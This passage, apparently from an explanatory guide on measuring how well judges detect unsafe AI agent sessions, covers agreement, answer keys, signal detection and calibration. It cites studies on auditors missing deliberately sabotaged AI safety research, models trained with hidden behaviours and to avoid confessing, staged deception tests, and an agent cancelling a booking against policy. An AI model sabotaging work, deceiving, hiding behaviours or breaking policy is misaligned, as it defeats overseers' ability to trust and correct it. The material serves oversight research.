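Safety experts also labelled each conversation, and they disagreed with the majority in 34% of cases. In 30% of the conversations, the expert said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe", while the reverse was true in only 4%. If people had made random mistakes, the differences should have been more even. The experts may have applied a stricter standard or recognised risks that the public missed. But inattentive raters who clicked "no" by default would produce the same pattern, so the comparison doesn't show who was right.

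People's backgrounds also affected their ratings. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) analysed these ratings together with a larger set from the United States and India. It found that the effects of race, gender and age depended on one another and on the content of the conversation. A developer therefore can't recruit one person from each group and assume that their ratings represent the whole group.

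Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate sincere disagreement from error. Retesting people after a few weeks would help, as it does with fingerprint examiners, because those who clicked at random would change many of their answers. The developer would also have to ask people for their reasons, in case they had misread the question both times.

### Resolving disagreement or keeping it

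One approach is to settle every disagreement. In *Workerville* (2026), experts labelled agent sessions independently, then discussed the ones they disagreed on until they reached one verdict and one written reason. They also checked that every event they cited appeared in the record. A single verdict suits safety decisions because the developer has to either release a system or hold it back. Discussion also corrects mistakes, which cause many disagreements.

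However, a discussion can end in agreement because one person is more senior or more stubborn. The final label also doesn't show how close the decision was, so a session that one expert reluctantly agreed to clear looks the same in the data as one that nobody doubted.

Aroyo and colleagues prefer to keep the disagreement as data. They argue that safety depends partly on culture and social background, so a single correct answer can hide real differences. If 52 of 104 people call a conversation unsafe, the developer may want to treat it differently from one that only two people object to. If those two belong to the group the chatbot insulted, a majority vote would discard the most relevant opinions.

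But this approach is expensive, and it can keep careless answers as if they were real opinions. Someone also still has to decide eventually how many objections are enough.

The choice should depend mostly on whether the question has a factual answer. Judges can check the log to see whether an agent deleted a folder, so it makes no sense to record a range of views about it. Whether an employer may have an agent read private messages is a question of policy. Someone with the authority to set that policy should answer it for all such sessions, so that the outcome doesn't depend on which judge reads each one.

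In either case, the developer should keep the original verdicts. *AURA-Eval* had reviewers decide the unresolved cases but stored their final labels separately from the individual labels. Keeping both takes almost no extra work and lets other people recalculate agreement or test an automated judge on the disputed cases.

### When everyone agrees on the wrong answer

Judges who read the same incomplete summaries can agree and all be wrong, and the omissions can even raise their agreement. In the earlier example, the summaries omit the decisive event in 30 of the 100 unsafe sessions. Two judges reading these summaries independently would each flag 90% of the sessions where the event appears, so they would agree on about 82% of those. Each would flag only 5% of the sessions where it is missing, so they would agree on about 90% of those, and both would wrongly clear about 27 of the 30.

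A bad rule can have the same effect. If the developer told judges to flag every session that contains a delete command, they would agree almost perfectly but flag many harmless sessions and miss every unauthorised payment. This is a danger during a pilot, because the quickest way to raise agreement is to replace a difficult question with an easy one. The label can also be misleading. One of the nine risks in LPS-Bench is inefficient planning that wastes time or money. Two annotators can agree that an agent did this, but someone who takes "unsafe" to mean "dangerous" would not call it unsafe.

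*Guarding with Judgment* (2026) describes a partial check for mistakes that judges share. Two people chose whether a system should allow, warn about, review or refuse each of 27,819 items, and they agreed on 85.5%. The project sent a further reviewer their disagreements and also 932 items, about 4% of the agreements, on which both people agreed but a separate model assessment differed. Most projects would have sent only the disagreements.

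A developer could use such a check at little cost, but would have to make sure that the reviewer doesn't defer to the model. The check also can't find mistakes that the model and the judges share. To find those, the developer needs sessions for which it already knows the right answer.

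## Testing judges on cases with known answers

A developer can obtain sessions with known answers by staging them, by training a model to misbehave, by collecting incidents that somebody later confirmed, or by paying experts to investigate ordinary sessions. All four methods mislabel some sessions, and when unsafe sessions are rare, a few wrong labels can ruin a test.

Suppose an answer key correctly labels the week's 100 unsafe sessions but also labels 1% of the 9,900 safe ones unsafe. It then lists 199 sessions as unsafe. The judge flags 90 of the 100 unsafe sessions and about five of the 99 mislabeled ones, so its measured hit rate is 48%, although its true hit rate is 90%. In a test with 100 unsafe and 100 safe sessions, the same 1% error rate adds only one wrong label, and the measured hit rate is 89%. This smaller distortion is a good reason to put many more unsafe sessions into a test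 than normal traffic contains, although such tests can mislead in other ways.

### Where the answers come from

In a staged session, the developer knows what happened because it arranged it. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), a researcher carried out 10 AI safety experiments honestly and produced 12 deliberately misleading versions, and 25 auditors tried to tell which was which. The researcher wrote down every planted flaw, so the answers for the misleading versions are certain. The answers for the honest versions are less certain, because an honest researcher can still make mistakes. If an auditor flags an honest project because of a real bug, the flag is a false alarm when the question is whether somebody sabotaged the work, but it may be correct when the question is whether to rely on the result.

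Staging works less well for deception, because the developer knows what the model wrote but not whether it meant to mislead anyone. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) examines a test that casts the model as a secret agent who has to tell the president whether some documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that they were, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a scene in a novel. When the researchers asked it who would write prompts like these, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. The test counts the reply as dishonest, so a judge who called it fiction would be marked wrong. In another staged test, Gemma 3 27B gave a wrong answer and then told the user it had done so on purpose, so it may not have been trying to deceive them.

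Taking the label from the model's written reasoning doesn't solve the problem because, as Smith and colleagues point out, any deception the model didn't write down then counts as honest behaviour. A judge who could recognise only written plans to deceive would get a perfect score. Labels, like verdicts, are safer when they describe what the agent did and leave out its intentions.

Some researchers train models to misbehave instead of asking them to. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or favouring one country's interests. The known answer applies only to the model as a whole, so somebody still has to label each session. A model that secretly favours one country may never show it in a conversation about recipes. The team also didn't remove the original model's quirks, so an investigator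 could report a real problem and be marked wrong because nobody had planted it.

Confirmed incidents are the most realistic cases, but a developer knows only about the ones that somebody noticed. Suppose the incident team confirms the 90 unsafe sessions that the judge flagged, and customers report two of the ten that it missed. The developer then knows of 92 unsafe sessions, so the judge appears to have caught 98% when it really caught 90%. Medical researchers call this verification bias. The developer can correct for it by also investigating a random sample of the sessions the judge cleared, but only about one in 940 of those is unsafe, so finding three would take roughly 2,800 investigations. Real incidents don't settle questions of intent either. Smith and colleagues argue that apparent deception in real use can be even harder to label than a staged case, because it has more possible innocent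 explanations.

That leaves expert investigation, which is slow. The experts need the full record, the customer's account and enough time to check both, or they will miss the same things the judge misses.

### When test cases are too easy

A judge's hit rate depends on how hard the cases are as well as on the judge's ability. Gaube and colleagues make the same point about oversight in general, where whether people detect errors depends partly on how detectable the errors are.

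How researchers plant a behaviour can greatly change the result. Sheshadri and colleagues had an AI investigator examine each of their models with various tools. The investigator identified the behaviour in 51.3% of attempts on average when the models had learned it from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. The average was 22.2% when models had learned the same 14 behaviours from example conversations and had received the stronger training.

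The choice of cases also affected which tools looked useful. On the easier group, the investigator succeeded 86.6% of the time with a tool that had the model continue many pieces of raw text. On the harder group, no tool raised its success rate by more than about 2 percentage points over ordinary conversation. A developer who tested only on the easier models could have given all its judges a tool that hardly helps on the harder ones. Human investigators might find different models difficult, but an easy test could mislead them in the same way.

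Judges who read a model's internal activations have a further unfair advantage with such models. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models trained on narrow topics. The training left traces that an AI agent could use to work out what each model had learned, even from activations on unrelated text. Normal training covers many topics at once and should leave much weaker traces. The paper therefore recommends mixing as much unrelated material into the training as possible without losing the planted behaviour.

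Staged cases can also be too easy because nobody chose them for their difficulty. In the experiment by Shenoy and colleagues, the researcher had to produce a misleading version of nearly every project, while someone trying to avoid detection could skip the projects where they were likely to be caught. Before seeing the audits, the researcher rated how easy each version would be to catch. The auditors didn't identify any of the planted flaws in the versions rated hardest, but these amounted to only two separate attempts, so the result is suggestive at best. The auditors were also no less suspicious of these versions overall than of the others. Staging made detection harder in one respect, because the researcher already knew each honest result, which a real wrongdoer often wouldn't.

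A developer can check whether staged cases are too easy by including some confirmed incidents. If judges find 95% of the staged deletions but only 14 of 20 deletions from real incidents, the staged ones are almost certainly too easy. Twenty incidents give only a rough estimate of the hit rate on real deletions (about 48% to 85%), but that is enough to show that 95% is too high.

### Sensitivity and criterion

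Once judges have taken the test, the developer can calculate their sensitivity, as before, and also put a number on their criterion. Both calculations assume that each session leaves the judge with an impression of how bad it looks, and that these impressions follow a bell curve. Unsafe sessions have a curve of the same width, centred higher up. The judge flags every session that looks worse than some cut-off. If $H$ is the hit rate and $F$ the false-alarm rate, then

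$$d' = z(H)-z(F), \qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H)+z(F)\right].$$

Sensitivity, $d'$, is the distance between the centres of the two curves. The criterion, $c$, is the signed distance of the judge's cut-off from the midpoint between those centres. The judge leans towards clearing sessions if $c$ is positive and towards flagging them if it is negative.

With full transcripts, the judge in the running example has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Since $z(0.9)=1.28$ and $z(0.05)=-1.64$, $d'$ is about 2.9 and $c$ is 0.18. With summaries that omit the decisive event in 30% of unsafe sessions, the hit rate drops to 64.5% and the false-alarm rate stays at 5%, so $d'$ falls to about 2.0.

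Meanwhile, $c$ rises to 0.64, even though the judge's cut-off hasn't moved and the judge still flags one safe session in 20. It rises because the unsafe sessions look less bad in the summaries, which lowers the midpoint between the curves. A developer who saw only the higher $c$ might think the judge had become more reluctant to flag sessions and tell the judge to flag more, when the fault is in the summaries.

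That advice would work badly. With a $d'$ of 2.0, the formula predicts that the judge could get back to a 90% hit rate by accepting a false-alarm rate of 23%. Even a judge who never misses a visible event would actually have to accept the two thirds calculated earlier. The theory assumes that suspicion levels for unsafe sessions follow one smooth curve, but the summaries create two groups, one with visible evidence and one with none. Developers can test for this by asking judges for a suspicion score from 0 to 100 and examining the spread of scores for unsafe sessions.

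Scores also let a developer see how other cut-offs would perform. Shenoy and colleagues asked auditors how likely each project was to be misleading. If every project scored above 54% counts as flagged, the auditors' hit rate is 51% and their false-alarm rate is 31%. Lowering the cut-off to 30% raises the hit rate to 82% and the false-alarm rate to 73%. $d'$ is about 0.5 at the first cut-off and 0.3 at the second, so no cut-off would have made these auditors useful.

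The AUROC, the area under a curve that plots hit rates against false-alarm rates, is a common way to summarise a judge's performance across all cut-offs. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe case gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing gives 0.5. The auditors scored 0.59, with a 95% interval from 0.37 to 0.77. The judge in the running example would score about 0.98 with full transcripts. The auditors had 90 minutes for each project, the full record, AI-written audits and permission to run their own experiments. Their task was probably much harder than finding an unauthorised deletion, but the result shows that access to a complete record doesn't guarantee that a judge can tell unsafe cases from safe ones.

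### From the test to a working week

Neither $d'$ nor the AUROC depends on how common unsafe sessions are, but the share of flags that turn out to be correct does. If $p$ is the base rate, that share is

$$\frac{pH}{pH+(1-p)F}.$$

For the judge who reads full transcripts, 90 of the week's 585 flags are correct, or about 15%. The same judge looks completely different at other base rates:

| Unsafe share of sessions | Correct flags, full transcripts | Correct flags, summaries |
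|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 93% |
| 10% | 67% | 59% |
| 1% | 15% | 12% |
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 1.3% |

A developer who tested the judge on equal numbers of safe and unsafe sessions could truthfully report that 95% of its flags were correct. An incident team using the same judge on real sessions would find that a much smaller share were correct, because unsafe sessions are much rarer in real use.

This change worsens the auditors' results even more. At a cut-off of 50%, they flagged 30 of the 55 audits of misleading projects and 17 of the 49 audits of honest ones, so 64% of their flags were correct. Shenoy and colleagues calculate that if only 1% of projects were misleading and nothing else changed, about 1.6% of flags would be correct.

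In practice, the auditors would probably flag less readily. They knew that about half the projects in the test were misleading, and people flag more readily when they expect to find problems. Suppose a judge has a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 10% in a test where half the sessions are unsafe, but rates of 90% and 5% at work, where unsafe sessions are rare. $d'$ is 2.9 in both settings, so the judge is equally skilled, but misses 10% of unsafe sessions at work instead of the 5% the test suggested. The gap can be larger, as it was for the radiologists who read the same breast X-rays in routine screening and in a session where cancer was common.

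So $d'$ is usually a better guide to performance at work than either rate from the test. But it is unreliable for someone who reads carefully only during tests, and it doesn't indicate what criterion that person will use at work. A developer has to measure the criterion during ordinary work.

### How many cases a test needs

A judge who catches all 60 unsafe sessions in a test may still miss some at work. If the true miss rate is $m$, the chance of catching all 60 is $(1-m)^{60}$. This is 5% when $m$ is about 4.9%, so the developer can say with 95% confidence only that the miss rate is below about 5%. When a judge misses none, this upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of unsafe sessions in the test. To show with the same confidence that the miss rate is below 1%, a judge would have to catch all of 299 unsafe sessions.

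A perfect score also makes $d'$ infinite, because $z$ has no finite value at 100%. The usual fix is to add 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of cases before calculating, so 60 out of 60 becomes 60.5 out of 61.

Most judges will miss a few cases. If a judge catches 54 of 60, the 95% interval for the hit rate runs from about 80% to 95%. If the 60 cases are split evenly among six types of problem, there are only ten of each type. A judge who catches all ten unauthorised payments could still have a true miss rate of up to 26% for that type.

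A test needs many safe sessions, even though they are less interesting, because when 9,900 sessions a week are safe, a small error in the estimated false-alarm rate becomes a large error in the number of false alarms. Three false alarms in 60 safe test sessions suggest a rate of 5%, but the interval runs from about 2% to 14%, or about 170 to 1,360 false alarms a week. With 30 false alarms in 600 sessions, the range narrows to about 350 to 700. Reading 600 full transcripts takes 300 hours, so a developer may prefer to pool the results of several judges and estimate the team's rate.

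These calculations assume that the cases are unrelated. If a developer makes 60 sessions by changing the file names in six staged incidents, a judge who understands one version of an incident will probably catch all ten versions of that incident. The test then provides little more information than one with six cases. The auditing experiment had the same problem because its 104 audits covered 22 projects on ten research questions, all by one researcher. That is partly why the interval for the AUROC is so wide.

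### Seeding cases into ordinary work

A developer can measure the criterion that judges use at work by placing seeded sessions among the real ones. Adding many unsafe sessions would change the behaviour the developer wants to measure, because they would be less rare. If each judge gets one unsafe seeded session a week among 80 real ones, the unsafe share rises only from 1% to about 2%.

In a team of 125, this yields 125 verdicts a week. If 90% are hits, the interval for the team's hit rate is about 84% to 94%, provided that the sessions differ. But collecting 60 verdicts from one judge takes more than a year. If the developer replaces the model every four months, each judge sees only about 17 seeded sessions from each version, and even a judge who catches them all could have a true miss rate of up to 16%. Seeding at this rate can show that the team has a problem but not which judges are responsible.

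Seeded sessions have to look ordinary. If they all carry a new customer's name or lack the small errors of real logs, judges may notice and read them more carefully. A developer can check for this by occasionally asking judges to guess which sessions were seeded. For each unsafe seeded session, it should add a safe one that looks similar, such as a deletion that the customer did authorise. Otherwise judges may learn that any dramatic session is a test. Reviewing the two sessions takes each judge an hour a week in total.

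Someone must also remove flags on seeded sessions before the incident team acts on them. If judges get feedback, the developer should retire each case soon afterwards, because people talk about the ones they missed. The developer should tell judges that some cases are seeded, because discovering it themselves would probably damage their trust. Knowing this may make judges more careful, which is good for safety, but the measured hit rate may then not last if the developer stops seeding.

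### Panels and shared mistakes

If one judge misses too much, a developer can ask several judges to read the same session. How much this helps depends on whether they miss different things. Suppose three judges read summaries, each with a hit rate of 64.5% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and the developer treats a session as flagged if any of them flags it. If their mistakes are unrelated, the panel's hit rate is

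$$1-(1-0.645)^3,$$

or about 95%.

Mistakes could be unrelated if, for example, each judge read a separately written summary that left out different things. If all three read the same summary, they all lack the decisive event in the same 30% of unsafe sessions. They catch nearly all of the other 70%, and in the sessions without the event, one of them raises an alarm by luck 14% of the time. Their combined hit rate is then

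$$0.7(1-0.1^3)+0.3(1-0.95^3),$$

or about 74%. Either way, the false-alarm rate rises to 14%.

| Rule | Hit rate, unrelated mistakes | Hit rate, one shared summary | False alarms a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 64.5% | 64.5% | 495 |
| Two judges, either flags | 87.4% | 72.2% | 965 |
| Three judges, any one flags | 95.5% | 74.2% | 1,412 |
| Three judges, majority | 71.1% | 68.3% | 72 |

Two judges who read separate summaries catch far more than three who read the same summary. Before paying for another judge, a developer should therefore consider showing the second judge something different, such as a list of actions that a program extracted from the log.

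A majority vote mainly reduces false alarms, from 495 to 72 a week in this example. It raises the hit rate only a little, and would lower it if each judge missed more than half of the unsafe sessions. Real judges would also raise more than 72 false alarms, because they tend to flag the same odd but harmless sessions.

In the auditing experiment, panels identified more flaws than single auditors but still missed many. Shenoy and colleagues scored auditors on how many of the 33 planted flaws they identified, with half credit for a partial answer. A single auditor scored 21.9% on average. Combining the best answers of two auditors raised the score to 33.9%, and using all the auditors who saw each project (three to six) raised it to 47.0%. The combined scores assume that someone can tell the right answers from the wrong ones, which the experiment didn't test.

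But no auditor found any part of 16 of the 33 flaws. In one project, all five auditors found at least part of the same major flaw, and none found the other two. Shenoy and colleagues think a late experiment in the record revealed the flaw to the AI systems that wrote the audits, and then to the people who read those audits. People who start from the same advice don't judge independently, so the findings of five such people are closer to those of one judge than to those of five independent judges.

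Medicine often uses *double reading*, in which two people interpret the same image. In many European breast-screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram, and a third radiologist or a discussion settles disagreements. If three equally good judges used the developer's summaries, with the third settling disagreements between the first two, they would reach the same verdicts as a majority vote, but the third would read only about 960 sessions instead of 10,000.

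The third judge would then have time to open the full transcripts, which would take about 480 hours a week, but the hit rate would rise only from 68% to 71%. In about 28 unsafe sessions, the first two judges agree that nothing is wrong, so the third never sees them. In nearly all of these sessions, the summary omits the event. A developer that uses double reading should also send the third judge a random sample of the sessions on which the first two agreed.

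Discussion can do better than voting when one judge has noticed something that the others can check. If a judge who saw the deletion always convinced the other two, three judges discussing the same summaries would find about 70 of the 100 unsafe sessions, nearly as many as under the "any one flags" rule. They could also talk each other out of many false alarms. But the judges may instead defer to the most senior one, so they should record their verdicts before they talk. The developer can then check whether discussion corrected more mistakes than it created.

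### The tau2-bench study

Answer keys are hardest to write when the question is whether an agent followed a policy. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested four automated evaluators rather than human judges, but scoring them required the same kind of answer key. The agents being evaluated handled 2,160 episodes from tau2-bench, a public test in which simulated customers make airline or retail requests and the agent must follow a written policy. In one episode, a customer asked to cancel a reservation. The policy didn't allow it, but the agent cancelled the reservation anyway, and the conversation ended politely.

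The first evaluator compared the final database with a prepared answer. The second was a language model that read the transcript, and the third was the same model also given the policy document. The fourth was a rule that checked only whether the task called for a change to the database and whether the agent had made one.

To find out which evaluators were right, Im and a colleague independently labelled 120 episodes. They read the policy and the full transcript, but didn't see the evaluators' verdicts, the prepared answers or the agents' names. For each episode, they decided whether the agent handled the request correctly, whether it followed the policy, and whether it was right to change the data or leave it alone. Before they started, a check showed that their copies of the records cut off long tool results. If nobody had noticed, the answer key would have been based on records with the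 same kind of gap as a bad summary.

The two annotators agreed on policy compliance in only 65% of episodes. They met, decided to judge only whether the final outcome complied with the policy, and labelled all the episodes again. Agreement rose to 74.2%, but kappa fell from 0.317 to 0.306 because both now said "compliant" more often, which raised the agreement expected by chance. Under the new rule, an agent that broke the policy and then repaired the damage counted as compliant, which a developer might not want in a safety test. The annotators settled the remaining disagreements in a meeting.

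After Im adjusted for how the episodes had been selected, the four evaluators matched the final policy labels between 59.5% and 67.2% of the time. None of them beat the 68.8% scored by simply labeling every episode compliant. The interval for that figure runs from about 59% to 78%, however, so this rule isn't clearly better than the evaluators.

The evaluators may still have learned something about compliance despite this result, because a rule that passes everything again scores well on accuracy. About 31% of episodes broke the policy. An evaluator that caught half of those and wrongly failed a quarter of the compliant ones would be right 67% of the time, while always answering "compliant" would be right about 69% of the time and catch no violations. The answer key was also unreliable on this question. When Im used only the labels on which the annotators had independently agreed, the evaluators'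 ranking on policy compliance changed, and the paper draws no conclusion about which evaluator judges compliance best.

The evaluators differed more clearly on forbidden changes like the cancelled reservation. The annotators confirmed 11 of them, and the language model that read the transcripts passed all 11, with or without the policy. The simple rule was guaranteed to catch all 11, because an episode counted as a forbidden change only if the agent had changed data when the task didn't call for it, which is what the rule checks. The rule caught 24 of all 53 episodes in which the annotators thought the agent had made the wrong decision about the data. With only 11 cases, a model that catches none of them could still have a true hit rate of up to 24%.

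Im also tried a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Without the policy document, it caught 34 of the 53 wrong decisions and failed 11 of the 55 episodes that the annotators considered correct in every way. With the policy, it caught 51 of the 53 but also failed 40 of the 55. In terms of signal detection theory, $d'$ is about 1.2 in both cases, while $c$ falls from 0.24 to -1.19. The policy document made the model much more likely to fail an episode but no better at telling good episodes from bad ones. A developer who had counted only the wrong decisions it caught would have mistaken this for a large improvement.

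Im suggests breaking the policy into clauses that a judge can each check against an event in the record. Two people can disagree about whether an agent "complied with the policy" and still agree on whether it cancelled a ticket that the policy doesn't allow it to cancel. Some clauses will still need interpretation, and a developer should probably keep those out of the test until somebody with authority has decided what they mean.

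## Measuring whether a judge's confidence is justified

A flag doesn't show whether the judge was almost certain that the session was unsafe or only slightly suspicious of it. If the incident team has time to review only 200 of the week's 585 flags, it should start with the sessions most likely to be unsafe instead of picking at random. To do that, it needs a probability with each verdict and some reason to trust those probabilities.

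A judge is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the sessions they give a 70% chance of being unsafe turn out to be unsafe. A single session can't show whether a judge is calibrated. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips explain in *Calibration of Probabilities* (1976) that one false statement doesn't discredit a probability of 0.7, but something is wrong if only 25 of 10,000 statements given that probability are true.

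### What to ask the judge

The developer should ask the judge how likely the session is to be unsafe, because asking how sure the judge is of the verdict can hide overconfidence in flags. The judge in the running example is right about 95% of the time. If that judge says "95% sure" after every verdict, the stated confidence matches the overall accuracy, but only 15% of the flags are correct.

Stating confidence in numbers is also safer than stating it in words. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe W. Ernest Cooke, Government Astronomer for Western Australia, who reported in 1906 on 1,951 weather predictions he had graded by how sure he was. He graded some of them "doubtful", yet 78.7% of those came true.

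How accurate a judge's probability has to be depends on the decision. Suppose an investigation costs \$200 and prevents a \$5,000 loss if the session is unsafe. Investigating is then worthwhile whenever the probability that the session is unsafe is above 200/5,000, or 4%. Saying 90% when the true figure is 65% doesn't change the decision, since both are far above 4%, but saying 1% when the true figure is 10% leads the team to skip sessions it should have investigated.

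### Plotting stated against observed frequency

The usual test has four steps:

1. Collect probabilities from the judge on sessions with known answers.
2. Group the sessions by stated probability, for example everything from 60% to 69%.
3. Calculate the share of each group that was actually unsafe.
4. Plot the average stated probability of each group on the horizontal axis and the observed share on the vertical axis.

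The points for a calibrated judge lie on the diagonal. Suppose a judge reads 100 test sessions, of which 38 are unsafe, and uses only two numbers:

| Stated chance of being unsafe | Sessions | Unsafe sessions | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 | 26 | 65% |
| 10% | 60 | 12 | 20% |

The first point is 25 percentage points below the diagonal and the second is 10 points above it. The judge is overconfident in both directions, because the sessions it calls almost certainly unsafe are often safe, and one in five of those it calls almost certainly safe is unsafe.

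With 40 sessions in the first group, the 95% interval for the observed share runs from about 50% to 78%, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap from 90%. A judge who uses ten different numbers is harder to assess because each group has fewer sessions. If seven of ten sessions in a group are unsafe, the interval is roughly 40% to 89%, which fits almost any number the judge might have stated. Lichtenstein and colleagues simulated someone who says 20% when the right figure is 35%, and 80% when it is 70%. On a test of 100 questions, this person could have up to a 50% chance of appearing perfectly calibrated.

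### The Brier score

The Brier score summarises a judge's probabilities in one number. For each session, take the difference between the stated probability $r_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 if the session was unsafe and 0 if it was safe. Square the differences and average them:

$$B=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(r_i-o_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. A perfect judge scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. In the example, each of the 26 unsafe sessions in the first group adds $0.1^2=0.01$, and each of the 14 safe ones adds $0.9^2=0.81$. In the second group, each of the 12 unsafe sessions adds 0.81, and each of the 48 safe ones adds 0.01. The total is 21.8, and dividing by the 100 sessions gives a Brier score of 0.218.

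Squaring the differences between stated probabilities and outcomes gives judges a reason to be honest. If a judge believes the chance is $p$ but says $r$, the expected score is $p(1-p)+(r-p)^2$, which is lowest, and therefore best, when $r=p$. If the developer averaged the absolute differences instead, a judge who believed the chance was 70% would get the best expected score by saying 100%.

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split the score into three parts. If group $k$ contains $n_k$ sessions with stated probability $r_k$ and observed unsafe share $\bar o_k$, and $\bar o$ is the unsafe share of the whole test, then

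$$B=\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(r_k-\bar o_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}}-\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(\bar o_k-\bar o)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\bar o(1-\bar o)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

*Reliability* measures how far the points are from the diagonal, so despite its name, a low figure is good. Here it is $0.4\times0.25^2+0.6\times0.10^2=0.031$.

*Resolution* measures how well the judge separates the sessions into groups with different unsafe shares, so higher is better. The unsafe share is 65% in one group, 20% in the other and 38% across the whole test, so resolution is $0.4\times0.27^2+0.6\times0.18^2=0.049$.

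*Uncertainty* depends only on the test. It is $0.38\times0.62=0.236$, and no judge can change it.

Together they give $0.031-0.049+0.236=0.218$.

### Calibrated and useless

Another judge could say "38%" for all 100 sessions without opening any. Since 38% are unsafe, this judge's reliability is a perfect 0. Resolution is also 0, because all the sessions fall into one group, so the Brier score is 0.236. The overconfident judge does better, at 0.218, and is far more useful to an incident team deciding which sessions to open.

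Lichtenstein and colleagues worried that people in calibration training would learn this trick, and suggested giving them the separate parts of the score. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) makes the same distinction for language models. A model's confidence may roughly match how often it is right overall without indicating which answers are wrong. In one of the paper's examples, reducing a model's error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers would mean discarding over half of its correct ones.

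### Moving to a lower base rate

Correcting the judge's "90%" to 65%, based on the test's plot, works for another set of sessions in which 38% are unsafe. The correction is badly wrong for the developer's normal traffic, where 1% of sessions are unsafe.

To see why, convert the probabilities to odds, meaning the chance that a session is unsafe divided by the chance that it is safe. Before anyone reads a test session, the odds are $0.38/0.62=0.61$. After the judge says "90%", they are $0.65/0.35=1.86$. The judge's statement therefore multiplies the odds by about 3.03. In normal traffic the starting odds are $0.01/0.99$, so

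$$\frac{0.01}{0.99}\times3.03=0.031,$$

which is a probability of about 3%. The evidence is as strong as it was in the test, but it now has to overcome a much stronger presumption that the session is safe.

In a normal week, this judge would say "90%" for about 2,300 of the 10,000 sessions, and 68 of those would be unsafe. At \$200 each, investigating them all would cost about \$461,000 and prevent about \$342,000 in losses. The judge's Brier score would be 0.191, while someone who said "1%" every time would score 0.0099.

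Correcting the judge's numbers for the new base rate lowers its Brier score to 0.0098, barely better than always predicting 1%. Yet the 23% of traffic the judge rates riskiest still contains 68% of the unsafe sessions. So developers shouldn't compare Brier scores between tests with different base rates, and a tiny improvement in the score can matter when unsafe sessions are rare.

The 3% figure is right only if the judge says "90%" at the same rates at work as in the test, which were 68% for unsafe sessions and 23% for safe ones. The rates at work may be different. If the developer filled the test with safe sessions that looked suspicious, the judge should say "90%" less often for ordinary safe sessions. If the judge did so for only 5% of them, the right figure would be 12%. If real misbehaviour is better hidden than the staged kind, the figure would be lower.

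The judge may also adjust to the lower base rate without being asked, and then the formula would repeat the correction. The developer could tell judges what base rate to assume, both in the test and at work, and leave the conversion to software. The developer should also investigate a random sample of the sessions that judges rated highly, to estimate directly what share of them were unsafe.

### Doctors and rare diseases

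Doctors' estimates give little reason to expect judges to make this adjustment well by themselves. In *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, 414 physicians estimated, before any test, how likely patients were to have various diseases. The median estimate was 10% for breast cancer, where the evidence suggested 0.2%, and 5% for cervical cancer, where it suggested 0.01%. *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* also found overestimates among residents, attending physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

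Doctors can still distinguish likely cases from unlikely ones. In *The impact of a rapid home test on telehealth decision-making for influenza*, clinicians' estimates correlated with those of a statistical prediction rule (r = 0.64), but 56% were too high by the study's standard and only 23% were close. If the rule is right, these clinicians had some resolution and poor reliability, like the judge in the example. However, they were judging written cases, and people may answer differently when their answers affect a real patient.

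### Hard questions and weather forecasts

Most experiments on calibration have used general knowledge questions. In these experiments, people are typically right about 75% of the time when they say they are 90% sure (summarised in Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980). In some studies, people were wrong about 20% of the time when they said they were certain.

In 16 experiments that Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed in 1976, people were overconfident on the hardest questions and underconfident on the easiest. The share of correct answers ranged from 43% to 92%, but average confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%. When people had to tell European children's drawings from Asian ones, or predict stock prices from charts, their confidence had no visible relation to whether they were right.

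The same researchers extended the review to 1980 in *Calibration of probabilities* (1982). The summary of the report version, which the blog Daily Speculations reprinted in 2023, again lists greater overconfidence on harder tasks among the main findings. Some psychologists later argued that much of this pattern comes from how researchers choose questions and analyse answers. Even so, a developer should be most careful when a judge is highly confident about the hardest questions, such as what an agent intended.

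Knowing the subject doesn't solve the problem. Psychology graduate students were no better calibrated on psychology questions than on equally difficult general ones.

Weather forecasters do much better. The US Weather Bureau collected tens of thousands of rain forecasts from April 1967 to March 1968. For the period immediately after each forecast, the stated probabilities differed from the observed frequency of rain by only 3 percentage points on average. Murphy and Winkler (1977) also concluded in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* that forecasters can give reliable probabilities.

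Weather forecasters answer the same question every day and soon find out whether it rained, even when they predicted it would stay dry. But a safety judge rarely hears about a session that he or she wrongly cleared. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* reports that, like weather forecasters, expert bridge players and professional oddsmakers get regular feedback and show little or no overconfidence.

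But forecasters weren't always so good. In 1951, eight forecasters in Salt Lake City made 1,095 probability forecasts, and their probabilities were too high through most of the range. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest that they may have been hedging, because people complain more about getting wet than about carrying an umbrella for nothing. Safety judges have a similar motive to exaggerate if their employer blames them for misses but not for false alarms. The developer can reduce this motive by taking responsibility for setting the cut-off for action, so that judges don't need to raise their numbers as a precaution.

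### Confidence in an AI system's work

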